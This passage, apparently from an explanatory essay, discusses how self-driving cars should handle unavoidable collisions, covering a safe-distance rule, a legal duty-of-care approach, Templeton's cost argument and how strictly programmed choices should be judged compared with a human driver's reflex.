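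d = v·t + v²/(2a_rear) − v²/(2a_front)

At 30 mph, a car that takes 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared should stay about 12 metres behind a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared. Calculating this gap doesn't require information about who is in the vehicle ahead, how old they are or how badly a collision would hurt them.

But keeping a safe distance doesn't help once another road user has closed the gap. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, points out that RSS does not explicitly cover unavoidable collisions. The car will still do something, whether or not its engineers planned it.

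Gerdes and colleagues at Ford based an approach on the duty of care that drivers owe one another in American law. The car obeys traffic law unless it has to break the law to avoid a collision. For example, it may cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if there is no oncoming traffic. When another road user breaks the rules and creates a conflict, the car still does everything physically possible to avoid hitting that person, but it may not endanger anyone else to do so.

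In the cyclist example, this rules out path B, because the oncoming driver has done nothing wrong. The answer stays the same whether the chance of hitting the cyclist is 10% or 13%. Gerdes argues that people who follow the rules would have nothing to fear from such a car, and that no system could reliably calculate the consequences of each collision. The risk totals are sensitive to small errors, which supports his second point.

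The approach has two weaknesses. First, it puts most of the risk on whoever made the mistake, even if the mistake was small or forgivable, as when the nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica ran into the road. Second, sometimes nobody is at fault for the conflict, as in Gerdes's examples of mechanical failures and falling trees.

The other is that "endangering" someone is a matter of degree. Crossing the line is slightly riskier with an oncoming car 300 metres away than on an empty road, but a car that refused every such risk could hardly ever pass a cyclist. Engineers would still have to judge how much extra risk is acceptable before it breaches the duty to the oncoming driver. They would need far fewer numbers than for a planner that weighs everybody's risk, and a court could examine the limit more easily.

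### Is a programmed choice worse than a reflex?

People usually give a human driver the benefit of the doubt after an unavoidable crash, as the Eno Center for Transportation's *Clarity for the Automated Vehicle Ethics Debate* points out. They may be less forgiving of a company whose software did the same thing. The argument for treating the two differently is that the driver had a fraction of a second to react, while the engineers had months to think, consult others and test the result.

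According to the Ethics Commission, a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully under German law but is not necessarily culpable. The driver's excuse depends on the pressure of the moment. If the act itself is wrong, an engineer who plans it in advance does not have that excuse.

Templeton (2016), in *Yikes*, accepts that programming turns an accident into something deliberate, but thinks the higher standard may be unfair and could lead to more deaths by delaying safer cars. Suppose there is one dilemma for every 1,000 road deaths and self-driving cars would halve those deaths. The United States has about 40,000 road deaths a year, so it would have about 40 dilemmas. Handling them perfectly would save 40 lives a year if it saved one life in each, while the cars themselves would save about 20,000 a year, or about 55 a day.

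This is a strong argument against keeping cars off the road until someone solves the trolley problem, but a weaker one against judging programmed choices strictly, because a simple rule such as braking in the lane takes little time to write. Templeton also said these questions would deserve more attention once the technology matured. Waymo's cars have since driven 271 million miles without a human driver.

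A better objection is that engineers write a rule for a type of situation rather than choose a victim. They don't know who will be in that situation, and the rule may lower the risk for everyone, so their decision is more like setting a speed limit than steering at a person. Unlike the driver, they also can't see the actual street. We should expect a well-considered rule from engineers because they have more time to think, but that extra time doesn't make every death under the rule a deliberate killing.

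A company also cannot escape the stricter standard by letting a network learn its own response. Even if nobody wrote down whom the car should hit, engineers can run the network through thousands of simulated dilemmas and see what it does. If it consistently protects its passengers at the expense of cyclists, releasing it unchanged is also a decision. That decision has larger effects than one driver's reflex, because every car in the fleet runs the same software.

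The important difference is therefore how much time someone had to decide, not whether a person or a machine was driving. By that standard, Waymo's choice of speed beside the queue in Santa Monica deserves closer examination than which way a car swerves in its last half-second.

Judging a rule strictly also need not make the manufacturer liable for every injury. The Commission compares collision-avoidance systems with airbags. A death caused by an airbag that inflates incorrectly is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything it reasonably could to reduce such risks. For a self-driving car, this would include finding out before release what the software does in a dilemma and being able to explain why it does it.
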